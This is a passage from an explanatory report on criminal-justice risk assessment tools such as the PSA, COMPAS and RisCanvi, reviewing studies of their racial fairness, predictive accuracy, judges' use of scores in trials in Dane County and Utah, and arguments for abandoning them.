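Recent studies of the PSA mostly leave both ProPublica's question and Northpointe's unanswered. The most detailed is from Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes Portland and adopted the tool in June 2023. Judges there use the scores to decide how closely to monitor people after release, not whom to detain. *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) covers 7,077 people whose cases had closed by December 2025, using each person's first assessment in that period. It reports how well the scores ranked people within each racial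 group, measured by AUC.

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing court | 0.630 | 0.607 | 0.635 |
| New arrest | 0.646 | 0.627 | 0.677 |

For both outcomes, the scores were slightly less accurate at ranking Black defendants by risk than at ranking defendants in the other two groups. Lovins and Magnuson consider the performance comparable and recommend that the county keep using the tool. The violence flag did little better than chance, with an overall AUC of 0.524, and the county had already decided not to show it to judges.

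Similar AUCs are weak evidence of racial fairness, because each AUC compares people only with others in the same group. The PSA could rank Black and white defendants equally well even if a score of 4 corresponded to a 20 percent chance of arrest for one group and 30 percent for the other. Lovins and Magnuson chart the outcomes at each score by race, but they use the charts to check that the rates rise with the score. They do not test whether people of different races with the same score have the same outcome rates, a test Skeem and Lowenkamp ran for the PCRA. They also report no false positive rates by race, and they left Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander defendants out of the analysis because there were too few.

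Evidence from elsewhere is more limited or older. In their December 2025 study of New Mexico, Severson and colleagues could not compare racial groups because race was missing for 65 percent of their sample. They cite a 2021 study of 10,289 felony cases in the county that includes Albuquerque, which found no statistically significant racial differences in how well the PSA predicted. A 2018 study in Kentucky found some differences that its researchers thought needed further investigation.

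A county could publish, for each race and score, how many people received the score and how many of them missed court or were arrested. Anyone could then check whether a score means the same thing across races and calculate the error rates at the county's cut-off. ProPublica needed a public records request and about 80,000 court records to do this for Broward County, but a county that validates its own tool already has the data.

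## How much accuracy the disputed inputs add

Defenders of a disputed input usually argue that the tool predicts better with it. Testing this means building one version of the tool with the input and one without, then comparing their predictions for the same people. Agencies do not always do this. The Dutch probation service, for instance, never tried OxRec without neighbourhood and income. Researchers have come closer to making this comparison, and have mostly found that a few inputs, chiefly age and past offending, account for most of the accuracy.

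### Two inputs against COMPAS

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with people who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. They recruited 400 participants online and gave each 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, listing the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. Participants were right 62 percent of the time about whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time. A formula that used only age and the number of past convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

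The comparison became famous as one between two inputs and 137, although only a small part of the COMPAS questionnaire enters the recidivism scores. The result was still embarrassing for the company behind COMPAS, which kept its formula secret, because a clerk could calculate the rival formula's prediction by hand.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants and four sets of data. Under conditions close to the original, they got nearly the same result, with people right 64 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. But the original participants had learned after every answer whether they were right, which judges seldom do. When the researchers withheld that feedback and asked about violent crime, people were right only 60 percent of the time, against 89 percent for COMPAS. Only 11 percent of the defendants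 were rearrested for violence, so answering "no" every time would have matched COMPAS. The participants did worse because they overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had told them how rare such arrests were.

Two of the four datasets came from states that use the LSI-R, and these are more relevant to the disputed inputs. Some participants saw only the five original facts, while others also saw the person's score in each of the LSI-R's ten areas. The extra facts hardly helped the participants. A regression that Lin and colleagues fitted ranked people better with the extra facts, but its yes-or-no predictions barely improved. Few people in these datasets had an estimated risk above 50 percent, so the best yes-or-no prediction was almost always "no", even when the model used the extra facts.

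This is good evidence that five facts are not always enough to rank people by risk. It does not show which other facts a tool needs, because the ten areas include a fuller criminal history as well as money, companions and attitudes, and much of the improvement could have come from the fuller history.

### Serious violence in England and Wales

In December 2025 the Ministry of Justice published a much larger test, *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried to predict which of 274,811 people with a conviction and a completed risk assessment before 2015 would be convicted of homicide or similarly serious violence over the next nine years. They used more than 1,500 variables from probation, prison and police records. About 4.5 percent of the men and 1.9 percent of the women were convicted of such an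 offence.

The researchers compared logistic regression with two machine learning methods that combine many decision trees. Because the outcome was rare, they scored each method on roughly the average share of its flags that were correct, across all possible cut-offs. Random guessing would score the same as the base rate, which was 0.045 for men. With the best 40 inputs, the choice of algorithm made very little difference. Logistic regression scored 0.137 for men, and the two tree-based methods scored 0.139 and 0.140. All three did better than the tool in use, but serious violence remained hard to predict. At a cut-off matching current practice, only 18 percent of the men and 4.5 percent of the women flagged in fresh data went on to commit it.

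Criminal history was among the strongest predictors for both sexes, as was age for men. Conduct in prison, especially assaults on staff, was the most useful addition. Removing all the prison data lowered the score for men from 0.139 to 0.133.

The more disputed inputs ranked lower. Housing problems never made the top 40, and no health input made the top 100 for men. Poor school attendance made the top 40 for both sexes, and problems with work skills made it for women. Alcohol was an exception, ranking as the second most important group of inputs for women. However, a low rank is weaker evidence of how little an input adds than the accuracy of a model refitted without it.

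The study was also a hard test for facts that change over time. An officer might have recorded a man's housing problems years before 2015, and the models used that answer to predict his conduct until 2024. A recent record of the same problems could be more useful in a tool that predicts conduct six months ahead.

Setchi and colleagues also tried adding records from two local police forces, which included dropped charges and incidents that never led to a charge. The records did not measurably improve the predictions. They covered only about 8 percent of the people, so the researchers could have missed a small benefit. But anyone who wants to use unproven accusations to predict serious violence will need better evidence.

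### Many models, about equally accurate

Near-ties like these are common. *Assessing Risk Among Correctional Community Probation Populations* reports that the most widely used tools predict about equally well. Statisticians call the existence of many equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give believable but conflicting accounts of the same crime.

The effect weakens the claim that a tool needs a particular input. Suppose one model uses past convictions, age and income, another uses past convictions, age and missed court dates, and each predicts correctly for 700 of the same 1,000 people. An agency using the first model can't defend income on grounds of accuracy, because it could switch to the second without losing any. But it would have to build the second model to know this, because the fact that alternatives tend to exist doesn't prove that one exists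 without income.

When two models are equally accurate, some people's ratings can also be arbitrary. The two models' ratings match for everyone only if both are wrong about the same 300 people. If their errors don't overlap at all, they rate 600 people differently, and whether each of those people is rated high or low depends on which model the agency happened to choose.

### RisCanvi in Catalonia

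Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often this happens with the inputs of a real tool, RisCanvi. Prisons in Catalonia have used it since 2009, and its results inform decisions on parole, prison conditions and rehabilitation. Its 43 inputs include nearly every disputed kind: lack of money, relatives with criminal records, criminal friends, hostility, low intelligence, mental disorder and "promiscuous sexual behavior".

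The outcome is a return to prison for a crime committed within five years of release. This is hard to identify because some people go back to prison for a crime they committed before their first sentence. Singh and Castillo worked with researchers from the Catalan justice department to turn the legal rules into a program that could label every case. This gave them 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi's own formula was based on.

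They then built simple scoring systems in two steps. First, they looked for the whole-number weights that best separated people who reoffended from those who did not. They coded every input so that a higher value was worse and allowed no negative weights, so stopping drinking or gaining a qualification can never raise a prisoner's score. It may not lower the score either, since a weight can be zero. Second, they took models whose error was within about one percentage point of the first model's and searched for those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Ten runs of the search produced 78 models.

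The 78 models had quite different weights, yet they mostly made the same predictions. All of them agreed about nearly 70 percent of the people released in 2019, and two models picked at random disagreed about only 9 percent. It could have been far worse. If every model is wrong about a share *e* of people, and the errors are spread as evenly as possible, two models drawn from a large set will disagree about a share of

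2 × e × (1 − e).

At an error rate of 35 percent, roughly that of the simple models, this comes to 46 percent. Most of the actual disagreements were about people close to the cut-off.

An input could thus have a large weight in one model and a small weight in another without much effect on accuracy, which undermines any claim that its exact weight is a scientific finding. But all 78 models could draw on all 43 inputs, and Singh and Castillo did not test removing the inputs on money, family and temperament together. Those inputs may be able to replace one another, so that accuracy would hold up if a designer removed any one of them but fall if all were removed.

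One proposal is to use the lowest score when the models disagree about a person, so a prisoner counts as high risk only if all 78 models rate them high risk. The table shows the results for the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29 percent reoffended. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders correctly rated high risk and the share of non-reoffenders correctly rated low risk.

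| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy | Largest gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 5% | 84% | 55% | 7.5 points |
| Complex machine learning model | 47% | 12% | 71% | 11.4 points |
| Best simple model | 43% | 17% | 70% | 2.5 points |
| Lowest score of 78 models | 28% | 31% | 71% | 0.5 points |

An outside audit had recommended the complex model, but the simple models match its accuracy. Compared with the best simple model, the lowest-score policy would give a high rating to about 200 fewer people who don't reoffend, but it would miss about 75 more people who do. Singh and Castillo defend this trade-off by the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and they accept that it reduces public safety.

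The improvement over RisCanvi is harder to judge. RisCanvi rates very few people high risk, so part of the difference may come from its cut-off, and the study gives no AUC that would settle this. The policy would also wrongly rate about 370 non-reoffenders high risk, compared with about 70 under RisCanvi. The researchers did not compare the policy with the obvious alternative of one model and a higher cut-off, which would also favour the prisoner in doubtful cases.

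The 0.5-point gap between groups is probably partly due to luck, since the same policy had a 14-point gap in the data used to build the models. Those data were also flawed in that, for releases from 2015 to 2018, they included only people who had already reoffended, because five years had not yet passed for the rest. Singh and Castillo say this flaw helps explain why choosing the lowest score works so well.

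### Whether fairness costs public safety

In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued that fairness constraints reduce public safety. If a court can detain a fixed number of people, it prevents the most crime by detaining those with the highest risk, whatever their group. Equalising false positive rates means departing from that rule. In the earlier example of two groups, releasing someone from group A with a 70 percent risk and detaining someone from group B with a 13 percent risk raises the expected number of reoffenders at liberty by 0.57. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found a reduction in public safety when they applied the usual fairness constraints to the Broward County data.

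Cofone and Khern-am-nuai give two reasons for thinking this loss is overstated. The first is that equally accurate models with smaller disparities nearly always exist. This is compatible with the 2017 argument, which compares a constrained rule with the best possible use of the risk estimates. A tool that falls well short of the best can become both fairer and more accurate. An agency has to choose between fairness and accuracy only after it has used up such improvements.

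Their second reason is that the 2017 calculation counts arrests as crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the "risk" that a fairness constraint ignores does not exist. That is right in principle, but in the example the exchange adds no danger only if the person from group A is really no more dangerous than the person from group B. If arrest patterns explain only part of the difference in their measured risk, the exchange still adds some danger, though less than the calculation implies.

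### What the causal analysis shows

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai support their argument by estimating the effect of race on COMPAS scores with three methods. One gives extra weight to people whose characteristics are rare in their racial group, to make the groups comparable. Another matches each Black defendant with a similar defendant of another race. The third, a causal forest, sorts defendants into many small sets of similar people and compares scores by race within each set. The estimates imply that Black defendants score 12 to 19 percent higher than otherwise similar defendants of other races.

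The weak point is the claim that the people compared are "otherwise similar". The article says that the analysis controls for criminal history, but its list of variables contains no count of past arrests or convictions, and no causal method can adjust for a fact missing from the data. The list also includes the recommended level of supervision, which may itself depend on the score. When Chouldechova included prior offences in her analysis, the racial gap shrank but did not disappear.

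Even a flawless estimate would concern only the scores, so showing that arrests exaggerate Black people's offending requires separate evidence about offending. The article cites another study that found a racial gap of about 11 percent in pretrial detention, and treats the similar size as a strong indication that biased arrests explain both gaps. But gaps in two different things can easily be similar in size by chance.

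The article also reports that an ordinary regression increased the racial disparity in the data by about 21 percent. But that regression was trained to reproduce COMPAS's ratings, so it cannot show how COMPAS used arrest data. Turning estimates into yes-or-no ratings can widen a gap by itself. If COMPAS rates 60 percent of one group high risk and 40 percent of another, a model given only each person's group will rate everyone in the first group high risk and nobody in the second.

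The test of fairness constraints used different data, which recorded who reoffended. These are the combined counts for 1,244 people when the researchers required the model to rate Black and other defendants low risk at the same rate:

| | Ordinary model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 210 | 20 |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 231 | 421 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 90 | 3 |
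| Non-reoffenders rated low risk | 713 | 800 |

The constrained model came close to equality by rating about 98 percent of people low risk. A court that followed it would release almost everyone, which may be a good policy, but a court could adopt that policy without a model. Biased arrests of Black people cannot explain the whole increase in missed reoffenders, because 47 of the additional 190 were not Black.

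A second constraint, on error rates, gave a more useful result. Total errors rose only from 292 to 300, while the gap between Black and other defendants in the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk fell from about 17 percentage points to 5. This supports the claim that fairness need not make a model much less accurate overall. However, the model rated 102 fewer non-reoffenders high risk but missed 110 more reoffenders, so whether the change is worthwhile depends on how a court weighs the two kinds of error.

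The causal analysis therefore does not establish that a tool can be made fair without losing accuracy. How much biased arrests reduce that loss depends on the crime, and the reduction could be large for drug offences. However, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think courts should be predicting violent crime, and for serious violence the national arrest figures for Black and white people are close to what victims report.

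## What judges do with the scores

A score affects a defendant only if it changes a judge's decision. *Man and machine* points out that a tool can predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions, because they may disregard it. Measuring a tool's effect therefore requires comparing the decisions judges make with and without it.

### The promise in New York

The best-known estimate of the possible gains comes from New York City. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues trained a machine learning model on past bail cases to predict missed court dates, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. They simulated detaining the defendants with the highest predicted risk. The city could have either cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent while detaining the same number of people, or detained up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in missed dates. Racial disparities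 could have fallen at the same time.

The researchers assumed that the people New York's judges detained would have behaved, if released, like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. They found some support for this in cases handled by lenient judges. Their estimate also assumes that judges aim only to prevent missed court dates and, most importantly, that courts would follow the model's ranking in every case.

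### What happened in Kentucky

Judges in Kentucky often departed from the recommendations based on risk scores. A 2011 law made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions, and judges began receiving a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone with a low or moderate score. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

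The law professor Megan Stevenson compared decisions before and after the law. According to *PSA Research*, a research summary from the American pretrial reform initiative APPR, she found that judges released more low-risk people without money bail but fewer high-risk people. Total releases therefore rose only slightly, and within a couple of years the release rate was lower than before the law. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime had increased. She told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and they faced no penalty for ignoring them.

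Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. Kentucky's judges already had the scores when the recommendation was introduced in June 2011. It applied to low and moderate scores but not to high ones, so Albright compared how much bail decisions changed for the two groups. She also compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off. The recommendation made judges 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to set no money bail, an increase of about 50 percent.

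Albright suggests that judges who followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature that wrote it if someone they released without bail committed a violent crime. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as an instruction. New information about risk cannot explain the change, because the scores were the same as before.

Albright's large effect is compatible with Stevenson's small one because Albright measured whether judges required money bail, and some defendants would have paid it and gone home anyway. Her data also end in 2013, before much of the later decline.

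The recommendation helped Black defendants less than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded to it less. This can widen a racial gap even if every judge treats the races alike. In an invented example, two counties have equal numbers of low-risk defendants, all of them Black or white. In the first county, 80 percent are white, and the recommendation raises the rate of lenient decisions by 20 percentage points. In the second, 80 percent are Black, and it raises the rate by 5 points. Across both counties, the rate rises by 17 points for white defendants and 8 points for Black defendants.

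### When judges override the score

Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's use of risk scores in felony sentencing, using the tool's staggered introduction and the cut-offs in its scores. The tool led judges to give shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. But the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

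Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and so lost much of what the scores could add. But a judge who is lenient because youth reduces blame has not misjudged the risk. Estimates like the one from New York may wrongly count this deliberate leniency as a bad prediction.

In a 2023 paper on bail, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant facts it lacked and reacted less to striking events. A court could in principle give only these judges wide discretion, but it would first need enough data to identify them.

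Judges in Harris County, Texas, once departed from pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time, according to a federal court finding cited in *Judging Risk*. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 later bail decisions by 21 magistrates there. Short decision rules based on facts such as age and earlier warrants reproduced most of the decisions, but between 2 and 33 percent of each magistrate's decisions did not fit any good rule. The researchers read the records of a sample of these exceptions and traced every one to an error in the data, charges outside the county, or details that came up at the hearing.

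But the magistrates followed different rules. Decisions in similar cases matched 76 percent of the time when the same magistrate made them, but only about 55 percent of the time when different magistrates did. One pair disagreed in 94 percent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. The 55 percent figure may exaggerate the disagreement across the whole caseload, because magistrates refused release on a personal bond in 82.5 percent of cases, and two magistrates refusing at random at that rate would agree about 71 percent of the time.

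### The trial in Dane County

None of these studies could randomise which judges or cases got the scores. Dane County, Wisconsin, did so from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, in the first randomised trial of a modern risk assessment tool in real court decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout only if the number ended in an even digit. The printout showed the PSA scores, the recommendation from the county's framework, and the age and criminal history behind them. Prosecutors could not steer cases into either group because only the clerk knew the next number.

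In both halves, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added facts about the person's work, family or record. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires a promise to return to court but no payment. Pretrial caseworkers, like the judge, saw the scores only in the cases with printouts, according to the research organisation MDRC (2023), so any effect could have come partly through the caseworkers.

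In an early analysis of 1,891 people from the first year, the judge gave signature bonds to 75 percent of them without the scores and 74 percent with them. The rates were close because the scores led to cash bail for some people and spared a similar number from it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report that the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70 percent of cases without the scores and 76 percent with them. When the judge's decision differed from the recommendation, the recommendation was usually harsher.

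It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, and a signature bond for someone who does not stay out of trouble. Let *q* be the unknown share of arrestees who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Then

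error rate = q − (share who got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble) + (share who got one and did not).

Random assignment makes *q* the same in both halves, apart from chance, so it drops out of the comparison. In the early counts for new crimes, the error rate is

- **Without the scores:** q − (494 − 211) / 943, or *q* minus 30.0 points
- **With the scores:** q − (503 − 202) / 948, or *q* minus 31.8 points

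A difference of under 2 points could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement in missed court dates or violent crime.

They also estimated that replacing the judge's decisions with the recommendations would have produced significantly more errors about missed court dates and violent crime, largely by imposing cash bail on people who did not need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge. These comparisons weigh both kinds of error equally, so someone who thinks a violent crime is far worse than an unnecessary bail might still prefer the harsher recommendations.

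Griffin, Danser and colleagues published the final results in January 2024 in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found modest shifts towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, signature bonds fell from 58 to 45 percent and bail of $500 or less rose from 19 to 30 percent. Yet 28 percent of people in cases with the scores had a new recorded offence, compared with 27 percent in cases without. Violent offences, missed court dates and days in jail did not change significantly either.

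The scores made little difference to the measures of racial fairness. In the early data, white people got signature bonds 77 percent of the time without the scores and 75 percent with them, while the figures for everyone else were 73 and 74 percent. Imai and colleagues saw tentative signs of a larger effect by sex, with milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom the tool rated as risky.

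Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations for the lack of effect. The PSA separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, and cash bail seems to have had little effect on arrestees' conduct. They estimate that only about 5 percent of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. The judge's choice made no difference to the conduct of the other 95 percent, so even a perfect forecast could have prevented little misconduct. They conclude that the tool caused no harm. That is true of the outcomes they measured, but more of the people with a score of 5 had to find money to pay bail, with no measurable improvement in safety.

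Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, question the design. A judge who sees scores in only half of the cases may ignore them in order to treat everyone consistently, or may apply what he or she learns from them to the other half. Either response would make the effect look smaller than it would be if the judge saw scores in every case. They propose randomly varying how often different judges see the scores. The objection is reasonable, though Kentucky's judges had a score in every case and still gradually returned to their old habits.

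### The trial in Utah

A second trial took place in Utah. The state courts' *PSA FAQs* announced studies in five counties, and *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports results from four: Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber. There was no hearing. Judges read the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account and whatever criminal history they chose to look up online, and half of the files also contained the PSA scores and recommendation. The trial assigned defendants instead of cases, so a person arrested again stayed in the same group. It left out people with records from other states that Utah's software could not read.

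The analysis uses each person's first arrest, 9,855 in all. In this table, the Dane County decisions are from the early data and the new offences are from the final report. The Utah percentages are calculated from the counts and shares in *Triage Score*.

| | Dane, without scores | Dane, with scores | Utah, without scores | Utah, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cash bail, all cases | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
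| No cash bail, where recommended | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| Cash bail, where the recommendation was stricter | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |
| New offence | 27% | 28% | 16% | 17% |

Utah's judges were much harsher than the recommendations, and the scores made them more lenient. In Dane County, where the recommendations were harsher than the judges, the scores produced no overall change. The same tool can therefore push judges in different directions, depending on local habits and on how officials turn scores into recommendations. Utah's judges may also have given the scores more weight because they had so little other information.

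With the scores, judges still required cash bail from more than 70 percent of the people recommended for simple release. The increase in new offences, from about 16 to 17 percent over two years, is small enough to be due to chance. This is mildly encouraging for reformers, since judges required cash bail from fewer people without a clear rise in crime. The main results do not include an estimate of the effect on racial gaps.

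### Scoring the effect of a decision

The Dane County finding that bail changes few people's conduct suggests that risk scores may measure the wrong thing, as Starr argued about sentencing. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that estimates what a defendant would do under each decision the judge could make.

They sort defendants into four types:

| Type | Released without bail | Given cash bail |
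|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new crime | No new crime |
| Preventable | New crime | No new crime |
| Backlash | No new crime | New crime |
| Hopeless | New crime | New crime |

In a backlash case, setting bail leads to an offense. For example, someone might lose a job while trying to raise the money and then steal. An ordinary risk score groups preventable cases, where bail would stop the person from offending, with hopeless cases, where it would not, because people in both groups would offend if released without bail.

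Suppose that 40 of every 100 people in group A would commit a new crime if released without cash bail, and 38 would if given cash bail. In group B, 20 would if released without cash bail, and 5 would if given it. A risk score rates group A as higher risk, but bail prevents only 2 crimes per 100 people in group A, compared with 15 in group B. If the court considers one bail order a tenth as bad as one crime, 100 orders are as bad as 10 crimes, so bail is worthwhile for group B but not for group A.

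The court can also count the regret of imposing bail on someone who never needed it. If there are no backlash cases, group B contains 80 safe people, 15 preventable and 5 hopeless. Adding another tenth of a crime for each safe person raises the total harm attributed to bail from the equivalent of 10 crimes to 18. Bail prevents only 15 crimes, so the court should release group B too.

Nobody can observe the same person under two decisions, so the data never show who belongs to which type. Imai and colleagues address this by restricting how costs and regrets may combine, so that they need only averages to compare policies. They must also assume that they know everything relevant that the judge knew. This assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because the judges worked from files that the researchers obtained, including the officers' written accounts.

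They then asked whether Utah's judges decided better with the PSA than without it. The answer depended on how much weight they gave to different harms. The more harm they attributed to cash bail, the better the decisions with the PSA looked, since these were more lenient. For some combinations of weights, it was impossible to tell from the data which decisions were better.

Imai and colleagues have proposed a framework but have not yet built a triage score for any court to use. Building one would be difficult if, as in Dane County, bail affects only about one person in twenty. It would also raise a new question of fairness. In the first calculation for groups A and B, the court releases people in group A, who are more likely to offend, and demands money from people in group B, who are less likely to offend, because bail works on them. That may prevent the most crime, but a defendant from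 group B could reasonably ask why he should pay more because he is easier to deter.

### Racial disparity and before-and-after evidence

The largest body of data on race comes from the federal courts, where pretrial officers advise judges on whether to detain a defendant. *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations* examines more than 650,000 cases from 2004 to 2024. Racial disparities in the officers' recommendations fell by 75 percent, with a lasting drop after 2011, when the federal system reached a marker of full use of its tool, the Pretrial Risk Assessment.

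This counts against the fear that such tools must widen racial gaps. A long series of data is also better than a comparison of two years, because it can show whether a change coincides with the tool's introduction. But the whole federal system adopted the tool, so there is no similar group of officers without it to compare against. A change in training, policy or the mix of cases around 2011 could have had the same effect.

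Local studies of the PSA have this problem in a sharper form. APPR acknowledges that most places introduced the tool together with other reforms, so the studies do not isolate its effect:

- **Cook County, Illinois:** The release rate for felony defendants rose from 72 to 81 percent, and about 83 percent of those released avoided a new arrest both before and after. The county had also cut its use of money bail.
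- **Yakima County, Washington:** Release rose from 49 to 75 percent for Latino defendants, with no significant change for white defendants. The study compared only 250 cases from before the reforms with 250 from after.
- **Mecklenburg County, North Carolina:** The largest change came at the first hearing, before staff had completed the PSA. The researchers suggest that the reform changed the courts' culture, which a score that nobody had yet seen could not have done directly.
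- **Lucas County, Ohio:** Researchers who repeated an earlier analysis could not reproduce its results.

Kentucky shows that racial trends are easy to misread. Stevenson found that risk assessment had no effect on racial disparities there once she accounted for trends that already differed between regions. The federal study measures only officers' recommendations, so it cannot show whether judges detained fewer Black defendants as a result.

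## The case for abandoning the tools, and the replies

If scores seldom improve judges' decisions, a court can reasonably ask whether it needs them. Before results came out from either of the randomised trials, many American reformers had already decided that courts do not need scores.

### How reformers turned against the tools

The tools were spreading fast when the opposition formed. The data scientist Ben Green (2020) reports in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* that the share of Americans living somewhere that used a pretrial tool rose from 10 to 25 percent in the four years to 2017. That year, several criminal defence organisations still supported the tools. In a statement quoted by Green (2018), they said that worries about racial bias should guide how courts used the tools but not deter courts from using them.

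In August 2018 more than a hundred civil rights organisations said in a joint statement that jurisdictions "should not use risk assessment instruments in pretrial decisionmaking" (quoted in Mayson, *Bias In, Bias Out*, 2019). They also set conditions for jurisdictions that kept the tools, including that a tool should never recommend detention.

Technical experts accepted part of the case for abandoning the tools. The Partnership on AI is a coalition of more than 80 companies, universities and civil society groups. In 2019 its staff and members published the *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, which lists ten requirements for responsible use and says they are largely unfulfilled. Nearly all the experts consulted thought that no court should detain someone on the basis of a score without an individual hearing. They disagreed about whether a better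 tool could ever make that acceptable. The report allows that courts might reasonably use scores to release people automatically.

The Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit that had promoted the tools for years, withdrew its support in February 2020. It said the tools could no longer be part of its plan for a fair pretrial system.

### California's Senate Bill 10

California had meanwhile passed Senate Bill 10 (SB 10), which prompted the Partnership on AI's work. The law would have abolished money bail and had courts sort arrested people by risk. Most low-risk people would have gone home, while high-risk people would have waited in jail for a hearing.

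The law would have put bail bond companies out of business, so they paid for a campaign to force a referendum on it. In November 2020 about 56 percent of voters rejected the law, which was on the ballot as Proposition 25. Human Rights Watch and the California NAACP wanted to end money bail, but they also opposed the law because they expected it to replace money bail with biased scores and wide new powers of detention. Because the law's opponents included both supporters and critics of money bail, the result is weak evidence of what Californians thought of risk scores.

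The vote did not remove the tools from California either. Counties may still use them, and state law requires pretrial agencies to revalidate theirs regularly. New Jersey requires a risk assessment before the bail decision. Illinois abolished money bail in 2023 and lets judges consult a tool, but not detain anyone on its result alone. The R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026), from a free-market think tank, recommends that every state require a validated tool but never allow it to be the sole basis for detention. That limit is a weak safeguard, because a judge who detains someone mainly for a high score can nearly always cite the charge as well.

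### Green's argument against the tools as a reform

Green's 2020 paper makes one of the fullest cases for abandoning the tools. Its main argument runs as follows:

1. A tool does not remove discretion. It gives discretion to the people who define risk, record the inputs, set the cut-offs and respond to the scores.
2. Political and institutional pressures in American criminal justice mostly favour detention, so these people will tend to use their discretion to detain.
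3. Because a tool looks objective, the detention that results looks fair, which weakens demands for larger changes.
4. So reformers who want far fewer people in jail should not rely on the tools.

There is good evidence that officials still exercise discretion when these tools are in use. After police in New Jersey rearrested several defendants whom courts had released on gun charges, the attorney general's office pressed the courts to have the tool recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their predicted risk. In 2017 the federal immigration agency ICE altered its own tool to recommend detention in every case.

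The second premise describes a tendency with exceptions. Utah's judges, for example, became more lenient when they saw the scores. The third premise has the least direct evidence. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures. Esthappan suggests that the tools may lend officials legitimacy, but the tools' errors may also erode it.

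Green judges reforms by whether they help to replace prisons with other responses to harm, the aim of the prison abolition movement. Someone who thinks courts should detain some dangerous people, and choose them more carefully, could accept everything Green says about discretion and still want courts to use a risk assessment tool.

### What a perfect tool would leave unchanged

Green also argues that measures of fairness narrow the question of justice. Suppose courts assess 1,000 people from each of two groups, 500 in group A and 300 in group B would reoffend, and a tool rates exactly those people high risk. The tool has no false positives or false negatives, and its ratings mean the same thing in both groups, so it passes both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's. A court that jails everyone the tool rates high risk still jails 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B.

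Green argues that if group A's higher rate results from segregation, poor schools and decades of harsh policing, the court is punishing people for conditions that society imposed on them. Measures that compare errors cannot detect this, because there are no errors to compare. The example shows that more accurate predictions cannot settle whether detention is just. It does not show that the court should release all 500, since each would go on to commit an offence, often against someone in the same neighbourhood.

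Green goes further and reinterprets the proof that an imperfect tool cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates when base rates differ. Green takes calibration to express formal equality (treating similar people alike) and equal error rates to express substantive equality (similar outcomes for groups). On this reading, the proof shows that formal equality in an unequal society must produce substantive inequality. But the perfect tool has equal error rates and still produces very unequal outcomes, so equal error rates cannot be what substantive equality requires. Green could reach the same conclusion from the simpler point that accurate predictions reproduce whatever difference exists in offending.

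In *Algorithmic Realism*, Green (2026) turns this critique into a method for data scientists. They would judge an algorithm by its effects in practice and apply the method throughout a project, from choosing the problem to retiring the tool. In a talk with the same title, Green proposes asking whether an algorithm reduces inequality instead of whether it is fair.

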